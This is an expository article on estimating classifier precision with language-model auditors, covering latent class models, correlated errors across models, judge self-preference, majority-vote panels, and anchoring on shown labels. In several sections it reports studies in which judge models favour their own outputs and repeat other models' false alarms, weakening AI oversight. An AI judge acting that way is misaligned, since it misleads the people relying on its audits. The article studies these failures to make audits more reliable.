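Latent class models estimate the accuracy of several tests without using a true label for any patient. They treat infection as a hidden yes-or-no fact and look for the base rate and error rates that best explain how often each pattern of results occurs. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, set out the standard version. Writing b for the base rate, S for a test's sensitivity and C for its specificity, the probability that tests 1 and 2 are positive and test 3 is negative is

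b × S₁ × S₂ × (1 − S₃) + (1 − b) × (1 − C₁) × (1 − C₂) × C₃.

The first part covers infected patients and the second covers everyone else. Three tests can produce eight patterns of results. The patterns' shares must add up to 100%, so they provide seven independent numbers, just enough to solve for the seven unknowns: one base rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two tests provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns, so solving for them requires outside information.

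Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that the tests' errors are independent once infection status is known. If so, the tests agree more often than chance only because they all respond to the infection, and the extra agreement can be used to estimate their accuracy. The model also assumes that every test measures the same condition. This assumption can fail even for chlamydia, since culture needs living bacteria and amplification tests don't. It could fail in an audit if the language models interpret the definition of a positive differently.

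Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, considers it reasonable to treat two tests as independent when, for example, they work by different mechanisms. Independence is harder to argue for in *Comparing urine samples and cervical swabs for Chlamydia testing* (2010), which applied a latent class model to 603 patients, because two of its sets of results came from the same amplification test, run on urine and on cervical swabs from the same women.

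When errors are dependent, the statistical model overestimates the accuracy of classifiers that share them. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 items are truly positive. Two language models each catch 160 of them and wrongly flag 80 other items, and they make the same mistakes. A person labels the same items with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the person's errors are independent of the models' errors. The two language models never disagree, so the only solution that fits the data treats both as perfect. It puts the base rate at 24% instead of 20% and attributes every disagreement to errors by the person, whose estimated sensitivity drops to 65%. This is an extreme case, but partial overlap tends to distort the estimates in the same direction.

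Statisticians have built versions that allow for dependent errors, but they have to specify which tests' errors are related and how. Results from three tests don't contain enough information to estimate this too. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that with more tests, models with different assumptions about the dependence can all fit well and still give different sensitivities and specificities, so a good fit is not evidence that the estimates are right. The FDA recommends reporting the range of results from several models and sets of assumptions.

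## Models that make the same mistakes

An auditor can make mistakes on the same items as the classifier, just as two medical tests can err on the same patients. Some of the agreement between the two models may then look like confirmation when both are wrong.

In the running example, the classifier's true precision is 47.6% and the auditor confirmed 30% of the wrong flags. Suppose instead that the auditor shares more of the classifier's errors and confirms 60% of the wrong flags.

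| | Confirms 30% of wrong flags | Confirms 60% of wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags confirmed | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong flags confirmed | 297 | 594 |
| All flags confirmed | 1,152 | 1,449 |
| Apparent precision | 61.0% | 76.7% |

The audit now reports that about one flag in four is wrong, when more than half are.

An auditor like this can look excellent in other tests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. It depends on each model's error rate and on the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Dividing by the classifier's false-positive rate f gives the share of wrong flags that the auditor confirms:

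a + ρ × √(a(1 − a)) × √((1 − f)/f),

where a is the share of all truly negative items that the auditor would call positive. In the example f is 1%, which makes the last factor about 10. Suppose that a is 5%. If the errors are independent, the auditor confirms 5% of the wrong flags and reports a precision of 48%, almost exactly right. If ρ is 0.12 it confirms 31% of them, and if ρ is 0.25 it confirms 59%. Testing the auditor on random unflagged items would not reveal the problem, because it would still label more than 95% of the negatives there correctly.

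### Why models share errors

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, suggest several ways in which separately developed models can come to make the same mistakes. Developers train on overlapping text, so a mistake that is common on the web can end up in all their models. They also use similar methods to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Many train new models on the outputs of older ones, a practice called distillation, which leaves detectable traces of the older model in the new one. If a developer trains a small classifier on a large model's labels and then uses the large model to audit it, the large model will tend to confirm the errors that the classifier inherited.

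Nobody has established how much each of these contributes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested one possible cause by giving three small models further training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, though the training was brief.

A vague definition can produce shared errors even when the models share no training. Suppose a classifier must flag "unsupported claims", and the people who wrote the definition meant to exempt common knowledge but never said so. The classifier may flag "Paris is in France", and an auditor that reads the definition just as literally will confirm the flag. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with another kind of automatic scorer and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the scorer's confident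 errors, even at high effort. Literal reading and unstated conventions are possible causes, but so are shared training and disagreement among the human raters, and the data didn't show which were responsible.

### How much the errors overlap

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions from the Helm leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, against 13%. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models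 rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Measured against human ratings, the errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company, architecture and size. When the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key, the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The overstatement arose because a wrong answer that both models gave counted as right. An audit usually pairs a stronger auditor with a weaker classifier, which is the case where the answer key overstated accuracy.

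Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option when each picks according to the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement is the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would reach. CAPA is 0 for models that agree no more than expected and rises toward 1 as they make more of the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

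Nine judge models also marked the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. The correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, after controlling for the accuracy of the model being marked. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from a smaller model in the same family, although that model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version. It marked as correct 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 51% on the multiple-choice version.

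Those models are now old, but newer models show the same pattern. Hossain and colleagues had judges pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68), compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight models. Using judges from different companies made little difference. The correlation was 0.42 for pairs of frontier models from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

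Error overlap seems to rise with capability, at least among models of similar strength. But when Hossain and colleagues paired a frontier model with a small one, the correlation between their errors was only 0.07. Part of that drop is arithmetic, because models with very different error rates can't make all the same errors. For models that err on 11% and 34% of items, roughly the averages here, the highest possible correlation is about 0.5. The observed 0.07 is still far below that limit, which is encouraging for audits of weak classifiers by strong models.

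An average correlation can also miss the errors that matter most. Kuai and colleagues measured how much a judge's precision dropped when it checked a particular model's answers. Across 18 models and three judges, the ordinary correlation between errors hardly predicted that drop (0.06). An index that gave extra weight to joint failures on easy questions predicted it much better (0.51). The result is an association, but it suggests looking for flags that both models get wrong on items most other models classify correctly.

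### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs or those of related models. Reports of it go back to 2023, but a judge that prefers its own answer may be right, because a strong judge often writes better answers than its competitors. A judge that got a hard question wrong may also accept the same wrong answer from any source. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a fairer test, which compares how often a judge favors its own wrong answers with how often it favors wrong answers from an equally capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

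Recent studies that tried to remove these confounders disagree. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of a set of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The judges weren't told which model wrote each answer, and telling them reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding names is a weak safeguard. The comparison holds the answer fixed, which rules out the simplest explanation, but it can't show that the outside judges were right.

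Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of prose, which removed most differences in style. Once they controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, self-preference disappeared and even reversed slightly. But judges scored selections higher when they were labeled as the judge's own and lower when they were labeled as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

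Style may explain some of the difference between these results. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that self-preference on a coding benchmark was especially strong for outputs that the judge recognized as its own. The bias remained among texts that were similarly predictable to the judge, so familiar wording doesn't fully explain it. A flag carries almost no style unless it comes with a written explanation, so an auditor is probably more prone to self-preference if it reads the classifier's reasons. However, these studies tested the scoring of answers, and none measured how often an auditor confirms flags from its own model family.

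Removing names and explanations would not remove shared errors, because an auditor that isn't told where a flag came from will still confirm it if it would have made the same mistake.

### Panels and majority votes

One way to compensate for an unreliable auditor is to use several and take a majority vote. If each auditor is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority's error rate approaches zero as more auditors are added. The table shows the share of wrong flags that a panel would confirm in three situations. In the middle column, every auditor confirms the same 20% of wrong flags, and the remaining errors are independent.

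| Auditors voting | Each confirms 30%, independently | Each confirms 30%, mostly the same flags | Each confirms 60%, independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 22% | 23% | 65% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% | 73% |

When errors overlap, no panel, however large, can get below 20%. The last column is worse because each auditor shares so many errors with the classifier that it misjudges most of the wrong flags, and voting makes the panel misjudge them even more often. Nine such auditors would give an estimated precision of 86%.

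Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a real panel on 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges came from seven model families, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

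n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Some of the items were ambiguous even to people, but the judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

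Models also made the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that average correlations between pairs of models can underestimate how often all the models are wrong on the same question. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed together on 5.2% of 330 competition mathematics questions, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 questions, but neither voting among those models nor choosing one model's answer could have produced a correct answer to any of them.

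Voting can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data. Together they were worth only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Picking the best single judge, as the comparisons above do, also requires trusted labels, which an auditor's user may not have.

An auditor can catch some shared errors without such labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about a claim and its opposite. If two models accept both, they share an error, because one of the two must be false. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but contradictions exposed only 2% to 11%. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

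### What a stronger or different auditor can fix

The best argument for a stronger auditor is that weak models make mistakes that are easy to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that checked answers with 15 that wrote them. The checkers caught more errors from weak writers, whose answers often contradicted themselves, than from strong writers, whose wrong answers tended to be coherent. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro checking mathematical proofs. This fits the low correlation between the errors of frontier and small models, so a strong auditor may correct many of a weak classifier's errors, though this advantage should shrink as classifiers improve.

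Choosing an auditor from a different model family also helps, but by how much varies. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models and found that they were better at checking answers from other families than from their own. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the answers it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

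But lower correlation doesn't always mean many fewer shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another version of the same method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's error rate mattered at least as much as the correlation, so a less accurate auditor from another family can be a worse choice than a more accurate one from the same family.

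*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an experiment with 150 errors planted in 30 documents and pieces of code. Two reviews by one model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a stronger model from another developer found 56.7%. But two reviews by the stronger model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger model rather than a different one.

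Giving the auditor different evidence may help more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge is most useful when it reads evidence the first model did not use, since two unrelated models will make the same mistake if both rely on the same outdated source. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which models that voted on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while checks against independent sources approved 22.9%. Those figures don't include how many sound proposals each method rejected. In the Tencent study, which measured both kinds of error, adding static analysis helped Claude Opus 4 recognize far more of the false alarms and slightly more of the real bugs.

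## Auditors that repeat alarms or change their threshold

An auditor's prompt often contains material besides the evidence about an item, such as another model's opinion of the item or the record of an earlier task, and either can change the verdict.

### Repeating another model's alarm

In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a six-step supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. A language-model agent handled each step and filed a report. An agent that noticed a problem in the records, such as a missing document, could raise an alarm and name the step where it thought the problem began. These alarms correspond to a classifier's flags. Arslan planted a defect in half of the runs and kept the others as clean copies. The agents in each chain were either all GPT-4.1 Mini or all Claude Haiku 4.5. The auditor, Qwen3-30B, read the initial documentation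 and the agents' reports and decided who was at fault.

The auditor's original prompt stated that someone had introduced a defect. In clean runs where no agent had raised an alarm, the auditor accepted this false statement 62% of the time for GPT chains and 83% for Claude chains. Arslan discarded those results and wrote a neutral prompt, which said that a defect might or might not exist and that reporting none was a correct answer.

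| Runs | Agents | Number of runs | Auditor blamed a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no alarm | Both | 7,996 | 0% |
| Clean, false alarm | GPT-4.1 Mini | 2,868 | 34.4% |
| Clean, false alarm | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 281 | 62.6% |
| Defective | GPT-4.1 Mini | 4,000 | 40.5% |
| Defective | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3,999 | 40.4% |

On Claude chains, the auditor blamed a company more often after a false alarm than when there was a real defect. The comparison is not quite fair, because the defective runs include some in which no agent raised an alarm. The 62.6% figure also comes from only 281 runs. The difference in how often the auditor blamed a company is much larger between clean runs with and without an alarm. But the records that set off false alarms may already have looked more suspicious, so this difference doesn't prove that the auditor was copying the agents.

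A second test gives better evidence. Arslan deleted the clause "Suspected origin: step N" from the agents' reports in defective runs, but kept the alarm, the type of problem and the agent's written description. The test used the original prompt and measured how often the auditor identified the step where the defect began.

| Agents | Did any agent name the true step? | Auditor correct with the clause | Auditor correct without it |
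|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

When the agents were wrong, the auditor did worse than the 20% it would have scored by guessing. But it found the true step in 60% of the same GPT runs when it read the full documentation instead of the reports.

Deleting the clause also removed useful information when the agents were right. At these rates, deleting it helps overall if the agents are wrong more than about a quarter of the time. The GPT agents were wrong in about 60% of these runs, so the deletion raised the auditor's overall accuracy on GPT chains from 26% to 36%. The Claude agents were wrong in 27%, so accuracy on Claude chains barely changed.

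A second auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gave similar results. Without the clause, its accuracy rose by 38 points on GPT chains and 26 on Claude chains when the agents were wrong. When they were right, its accuracy fell by 7 and 6 points, though the 7-point loss could be due to chance. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also gained between 8.5 and 39 points when the agents were wrong. In a simulated software-delivery chain, the gains were 48 and 61 points, with no clear loss when the agents were right. Arslan did not repeat the neutral-prompt test with another auditor, so the 62.6% comes from one mid-sized model in one simulated setting.

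Auditors don't always repeat false alarms. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions along with notes from a static analyser, some of them fabricated. A false note that a safety check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it. But a false note that a check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points. Each false alarm was a specific claim that the model could test against the code in its prompt, whereas Arslan's auditor had less to test the agents' suspicions against.

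### Measuring skill and readiness to flag separately

A change in the prompt can also make a model flag fewer items without making it any better at telling errors from correct work. Signal detection theory separates how readily a model flags items from how well it distinguishes faulty items from correct ones. It assumes that the model finds some amount of apparent evidence of an error in each item, and flags the item if that amount is above a threshold. The amounts for faulty and correct items form two overlapping bell curves, usually assumed to have the same width.

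The distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the model tells the two kinds of item apart, and is 0 if the model can't do so at all. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative criterion means that the model flags readily, and a positive one means that it is reluctant. Both come from the hit rate, which is another name for sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate, which is the false-positive rate:

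d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(90%) is 1.28. Percentages below 50% mirror those above it, so z(20%) is -0.84. The table applies the formulas to two invented auditors that check solutions for errors.

| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
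| Hit rate | 90% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 10% |
| d′ | 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 |
| c | −½ × (1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22 | −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) = +0.22 |

Auditor B is more lenient than Auditor A but no more skilled. It raises half as many false alarms and misses twice as many errors. An auditor with A's hit rate and B's false-alarm rate would have a d′ of 2.56.

### Leniency after an earlier repair

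Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, found that an earlier task can shift the threshold in this way. Three open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Ministral-3-14B, checked step-by-step solutions to math problems. People had verified 929 solutions as correct, so any error a model reported in them was a false alarm. Another 929 contained errors.

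In the main condition, which used half of the correct solutions, the prompt began with an exchange in which the same model audited a different solution and then wrote a corrected version. In the control condition, the prompt began with an exchange of about the same length in which the model restated a problem. Both prompts then used the same request to audit the new solution.

The earlier repair lowered the three models' false-alarm rates by 4.0, 3.6 and 8.8 percentage points compared with the control. Without any earlier exchange, the rates were 19%, 23% and 69%. Each model's rate dropped with all five wordings of the request.

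The models also caught slightly fewer real errors. Adding the earlier exchange lowered Ministral's false-alarm rate from 69.1% to 62.6% and its hit rate from 96.9% to 95.7%. By the formulas above, its d′ barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.40, while its criterion rose from −1.18 to −1.02. In all 15 combinations of model and wording, the criterion moved toward flagging less, and 13 of those shifts were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. None of the changes in d′ was significant. However, a change in d′ had to be twice as large as a change in the criterion to reach significance, and most of the estimated changes in d′ were slightly positive, so the models may have become slightly better at distinguishing errors from correct classifications.

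The leniency was probably an improvement here. One of the researchers reread 50 of Ministral's false alarms and found 41 plainly wrong, 8 defensible on a stricter reading and 1 apparently a real error that the dataset had missed. But other models may not shift in the same direction. The researchers had excluded two Gemma models because instructions to be strict or lenient hardly affected them, and an earlier repair raised the false-alarm rate of one of these by 1.6 points.

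A shift of this size would noticeably change an audit's result, even with the same classifier and an equally skilled auditor. In the running example, the auditor confirms 95% of the right flags and 30% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 2.17 and a criterion of −0.56. If the criterion rose by 0.16, as Ministral's did, and d′ stayed the same, the apparent precision would fall from 61% to 57%. If the criterion fell by 0.16 instead, the apparent precision would rise to 65%.

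### More actions per call, more rejections

Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, found a related pattern in models that approve or reject an agent's planned actions. They varied how many actions the model reviewed in one call. Each bad plan was identical to a good one except for the last action, which they replaced with a wrong one that the software would still accept, such as exchanging the item a customer had asked about for a version the customer didn't want. The table shows results for two of the six models on plans for a retail agent.

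| Actions reviewed per call | GPT-5.6 Sol: bad plans rejected | GPT-5.6 Sol: good plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: bad plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: good plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 9.7% | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 54.8% | 100% | 32.3% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At eight actions per call, both models rejected everything, including the good plans, so their verdicts did not distinguish good plans from bad ones. Longer reviews therefore seem to work better if only the bad plans are counted. All six models distinguished good plans from bad ones best when they reviewed one or two actions at a time, both here and in a second set of tasks that used several apps.

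On the retail plans, the models' error scores also became worse at separating bad plans from good ones, so the change was more than a shift in the threshold. One cause was that a model reviewing eight planned actions can't see what the first seven would return. When the researchers supplied those results, Llama-3.3-70B's rejection rate for good eight-action plans fell from 94% to 29%. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 31 good retail plans. They may also overstate the problem in practice, since Llama rejected only 28% of correct eight-action plans that another model had drafted.

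### Checking labels by replaying actions

Han and colleagues also confirmed, without using a model, that the wrong actions they planted were wrong. For each pair, they restored the database to its state before the final action, applied the correct action to one copy and the wrong action to another, and compared the results. The databases differed in all 200 retail pairs and in all 188 pairs from the other set that they could test. In two more pairs, the supposedly correct action failed when they replayed it. Both benchmarks define success by the final state of the database, so a difference there matters directly to the score. The check would not suit a task with several acceptable outcomes.

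The researchers then asked GPT-5.6 and Opus 4.8 about 150 pairs, without saying which action was planted. The replay covered 131 of the bad actions.

| Verdict on the 131 bad actions | GPT-5.6 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the action violated the task | 77 | 89 |
| Disagreed | 1 | 2 |
| Uncertain | 53 | 40 |

The two models rarely contradicted the replay, but they were often uncertain. This matters for audits that allow a third label such as "ambiguous". GPT-5.6 confirmed 99% of the bad actions when uncertain cases were excluded, but only 59% when they were counted as unconfirmed. It was also uncertain about 81 of the 150 good actions, compared with 26 for Opus. The researchers therefore relied on the replay for their labels and used the models only as supporting evidence.

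*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) takes a similar approach to software warnings. A language model picks out the relevant code and sets up a small test, but a formal analyser decides whether the error can occur. The test set contained 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. Depending on the language model, the method removed 49% to 64% of the false alarms and none of the bugs. Methods that left the final decision to a language model missed confirmed bugs with every model tested. The formal method leaves many warnings unresolved, so an audit that used it would give only a lower limit on the share of warnings that are false alarms. On this test set, that limit would be between 39% and 51%, while the true share is 80%.

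### Telling the auditor about the flag

Most false-positive audits have no such mechanical check. The auditor reads the item, and its prompt often includes the classifier's flag and reasons. An auditor that tends to agree with what it is shown will confirm more wrong flags and overestimate the classifier's precision.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this with 441 business messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. A small model, Llama-3-8B, had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 then relabeled those messages, with or without seeing the earlier label.

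| GPT-4.1's answer on the mislabeled messages | Earlier label hidden | Earlier label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong label | 66% | 82% |
| Correct label | 22% | 11% |

GPT-4.1 corrected half as many of Llama's mistakes when the prompt showed it Llama's wrong label. That prompt also gave an attempt number, but telling GPT-4.1 only that the item was a revision made almost no difference. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a made-up wrong label for messages that Llama had labeled correctly, it switched to that label in 10% of the cases it had otherwise got right. Even without seeing the earlier label, GPT-4.1 repeated two-thirds of Llama's mistakes, an example of the shared errors discussed earlier.

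Showing the auditor a label can also shift its threshold. Liu and Gao cite work by Shahriar and colleagues in which eight models reviewed code that came with notes, such as an automated tool's "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE" verdict. The notes mainly changed how readily the models flagged code, not how well they told vulnerable code from safe code.

Telling the auditor to ignore the earlier verdict does not reliably remove its influence. In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a warning prevented the average loss of accuracy on messages with a made-up wrong label. But on messages that Llama had mislabeled, showing the label cut corrections from 30% to 23% even with the warning. The warning also failed to reduce the effect of an earlier score in a separate grading task. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges missed errors when they relied on an incomplete record. When warned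 about the record, three judges caught most of the errors they had missed, but their false alarms also returned. They seemed to ignore the record instead of weighing it against the text.

### Blinding and unflagged items

The direct solution is a blinded audit, in which the auditor doesn't see the classifier's decision or its reasons. The auditor is prompted to judge whether the item meets the definition of a positive, not whether a flag is correct. Crayton's two auditors worked this way. The best evidence that blinding helps comes from the experiments by Arslan and by Kapetanovic and colleagues, in which removing another model's conclusion made the auditor much more accurate when that conclusion was wrong.

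Other kinds of reference information can cause the same problem. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, used model judges to compare AI descriptions of short animations with published human results. The judges' prompt at first included the average human score for each animation, but the researchers removed it because it made the comparison partly circular.

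Hiding an earlier conversation seems to achieve less than hiding an earlier verdict. Song found F1 scores of 28.6% for reviews in a fresh session and 27.1% for reviews in the session that had produced the work, a difference that could be due to chance. However, *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a second review worked better in a fresh session than in the same one.

An auditing team can measure how labels affect its own auditor. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare the same summaries with no source labels, correct labels, swapped labels and meaningless badges, and found that labels changed both the verdicts and the explanations. The team could run the same sample through its auditor three times, once unmarked, once marked "flagged" and once marked "not flagged". If the marks change the share of items the auditor classifies as positive, they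 are affecting the estimate.

An auditor that doesn't see the classifier's reasons may overlook evidence they point to. Researchers can record a blind verdict first and then show the auditor the reasons. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) did this with human reviewers who judged whether patients qualified for clinical trials. The reviewers first decided without seeing the reference verdict. If they disagreed with it, they read the reasoning behind it and could then revise their answer, keep it or call the case ambiguous. As with the disputed chlamydia tests, researchers who reopen only the disagreements should report the original verdicts separately.

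A blinded audit can also include items that the classifier did not flag. If every item was flagged, a person or model reviewing them in one session may come to expect positives. Unflagged items make that expectation less reliable and show how often the auditor calls ordinary items positive. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), GPT-5.4 used the same prompt to recheck all 606 claims that a smaller system had rejected and 300 that it had accepted. A clinical expert, who saw neither model's verdict, then read the 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed and 89 drawn at random from the rest. The researchers weighted this sample to estimate how many incorrect claims the system had missed.

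There is less evidence that mixing in unflagged items makes the verdicts on flagged items more accurate. None of these experiments compared the same audit with and without unflagged items. It is also unclear whether an auditor's expectations about the base rate matter much. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026), telling models the true share of relevant studies had a small effect when they judged studies one at a time and little or none when they judged them in batches.

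The mixed items should go to the auditor in separate calls. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had small open-weight models judge 2,000 items in batches of 25, then shuffled the items into new batches. Shuffling changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on two tasks, detecting harmful comments and grading short answers. For somewhat larger models, it changed 6% to 15%. Overall accuracy hardly moved, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. A majority vote over nine orders of the same batch still left more than half of the changes, because some of the effect came from which items shared the prompt.

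## Physicians check an auditor's written reasons

An auditor usually gives written reasons for its verdicts, so an expert can check its work by reading them. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) tried this with MedCalc-Bench in *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. The benchmark tests whether language models can calculate medical scores, such as a measure of kidney function, from a patient's notes.

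The benchmark has 1,047 test items, each consisting of a published case report, a question about one of 55 common scores, and a reference label. To make the labels, the benchmark's creators had GPT-4 extract the relevant values from each report, then ran a program they had written for that score. They said they had checked the extracted values by hand, but didn't say how often GPT-4 had been wrong. This labeling process serves as the classifier here, and the auditor decides which of its labels are wrong.

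### The audit

The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Ye and colleagues gave it the case report, the question, the original label, the values GPT-4 had extracted, and an explanation of the calculation. They asked it to review this material, look up the accepted rules for the score, recalculate the score if possible, and say whether the label was correct. They told it to overlook rounding differences and reject only labels with clinically significant errors.

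One question asked for a patient's anion gap, a measure of acid in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin. The original label was −2.75. In its critique, the auditor noted that the albumin value behind this label, 17.1 g/dL, was physiologically impossible, and that GPT-4 had taken it from the hemoglobin result. The report gave no albumin value, so the question had no answer. A reader can confirm this quickly, because the standard formula with the hemoglobin value in place of albumin gives exactly the original label:

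136 − (101 + 5) + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75.

Another question asked for a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The original arithmetic was right, but the auditor objected that the correction made no sense for this patient.

Ye and colleagues ran the auditor five times on each item and counted a label as a likely error only if at least four runs rejected it. This rule flagged 279 labels (26.6%), across 40 of the 55 scores. Ye and colleagues think the true number of errors is probably higher, because the rule is strict. If each run independently has a 70% chance of rejecting a wrong label, at least four of the five runs will reject it only 53% of the time. The rule would almost never flag a correct label that each run has a 10% chance of rejecting.

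A physician then chose seven of the rejected items from his own specialty, read each with the auditor's critique, and agreed with all seven critiques. He picked the items himself, so they may not be typical, and he knew the auditor's conclusions before he formed his own view. Even with a random sample, seven agreements out of seven would give a Wilson interval of 65% to 100% for the share of sound critiques. Nobody reported a similar check of the 768 labels that the auditor did not reject.

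The auditor's verdicts were not independent of the original labels either, because it saw each label and its derivation. Seeing the labels may have led it to accept some wrong ones, much as GPT-4.1 corrected fewer mislabeled business messages when it could see the earlier label. But the auditor could also see that a GPT model had produced the answer, which may have made it check more strictly. Access to the derivation clearly helped the auditor identify exactly where a calculation had gone wrong, as with the hemoglobin value.

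### Labels recalculated from scratch

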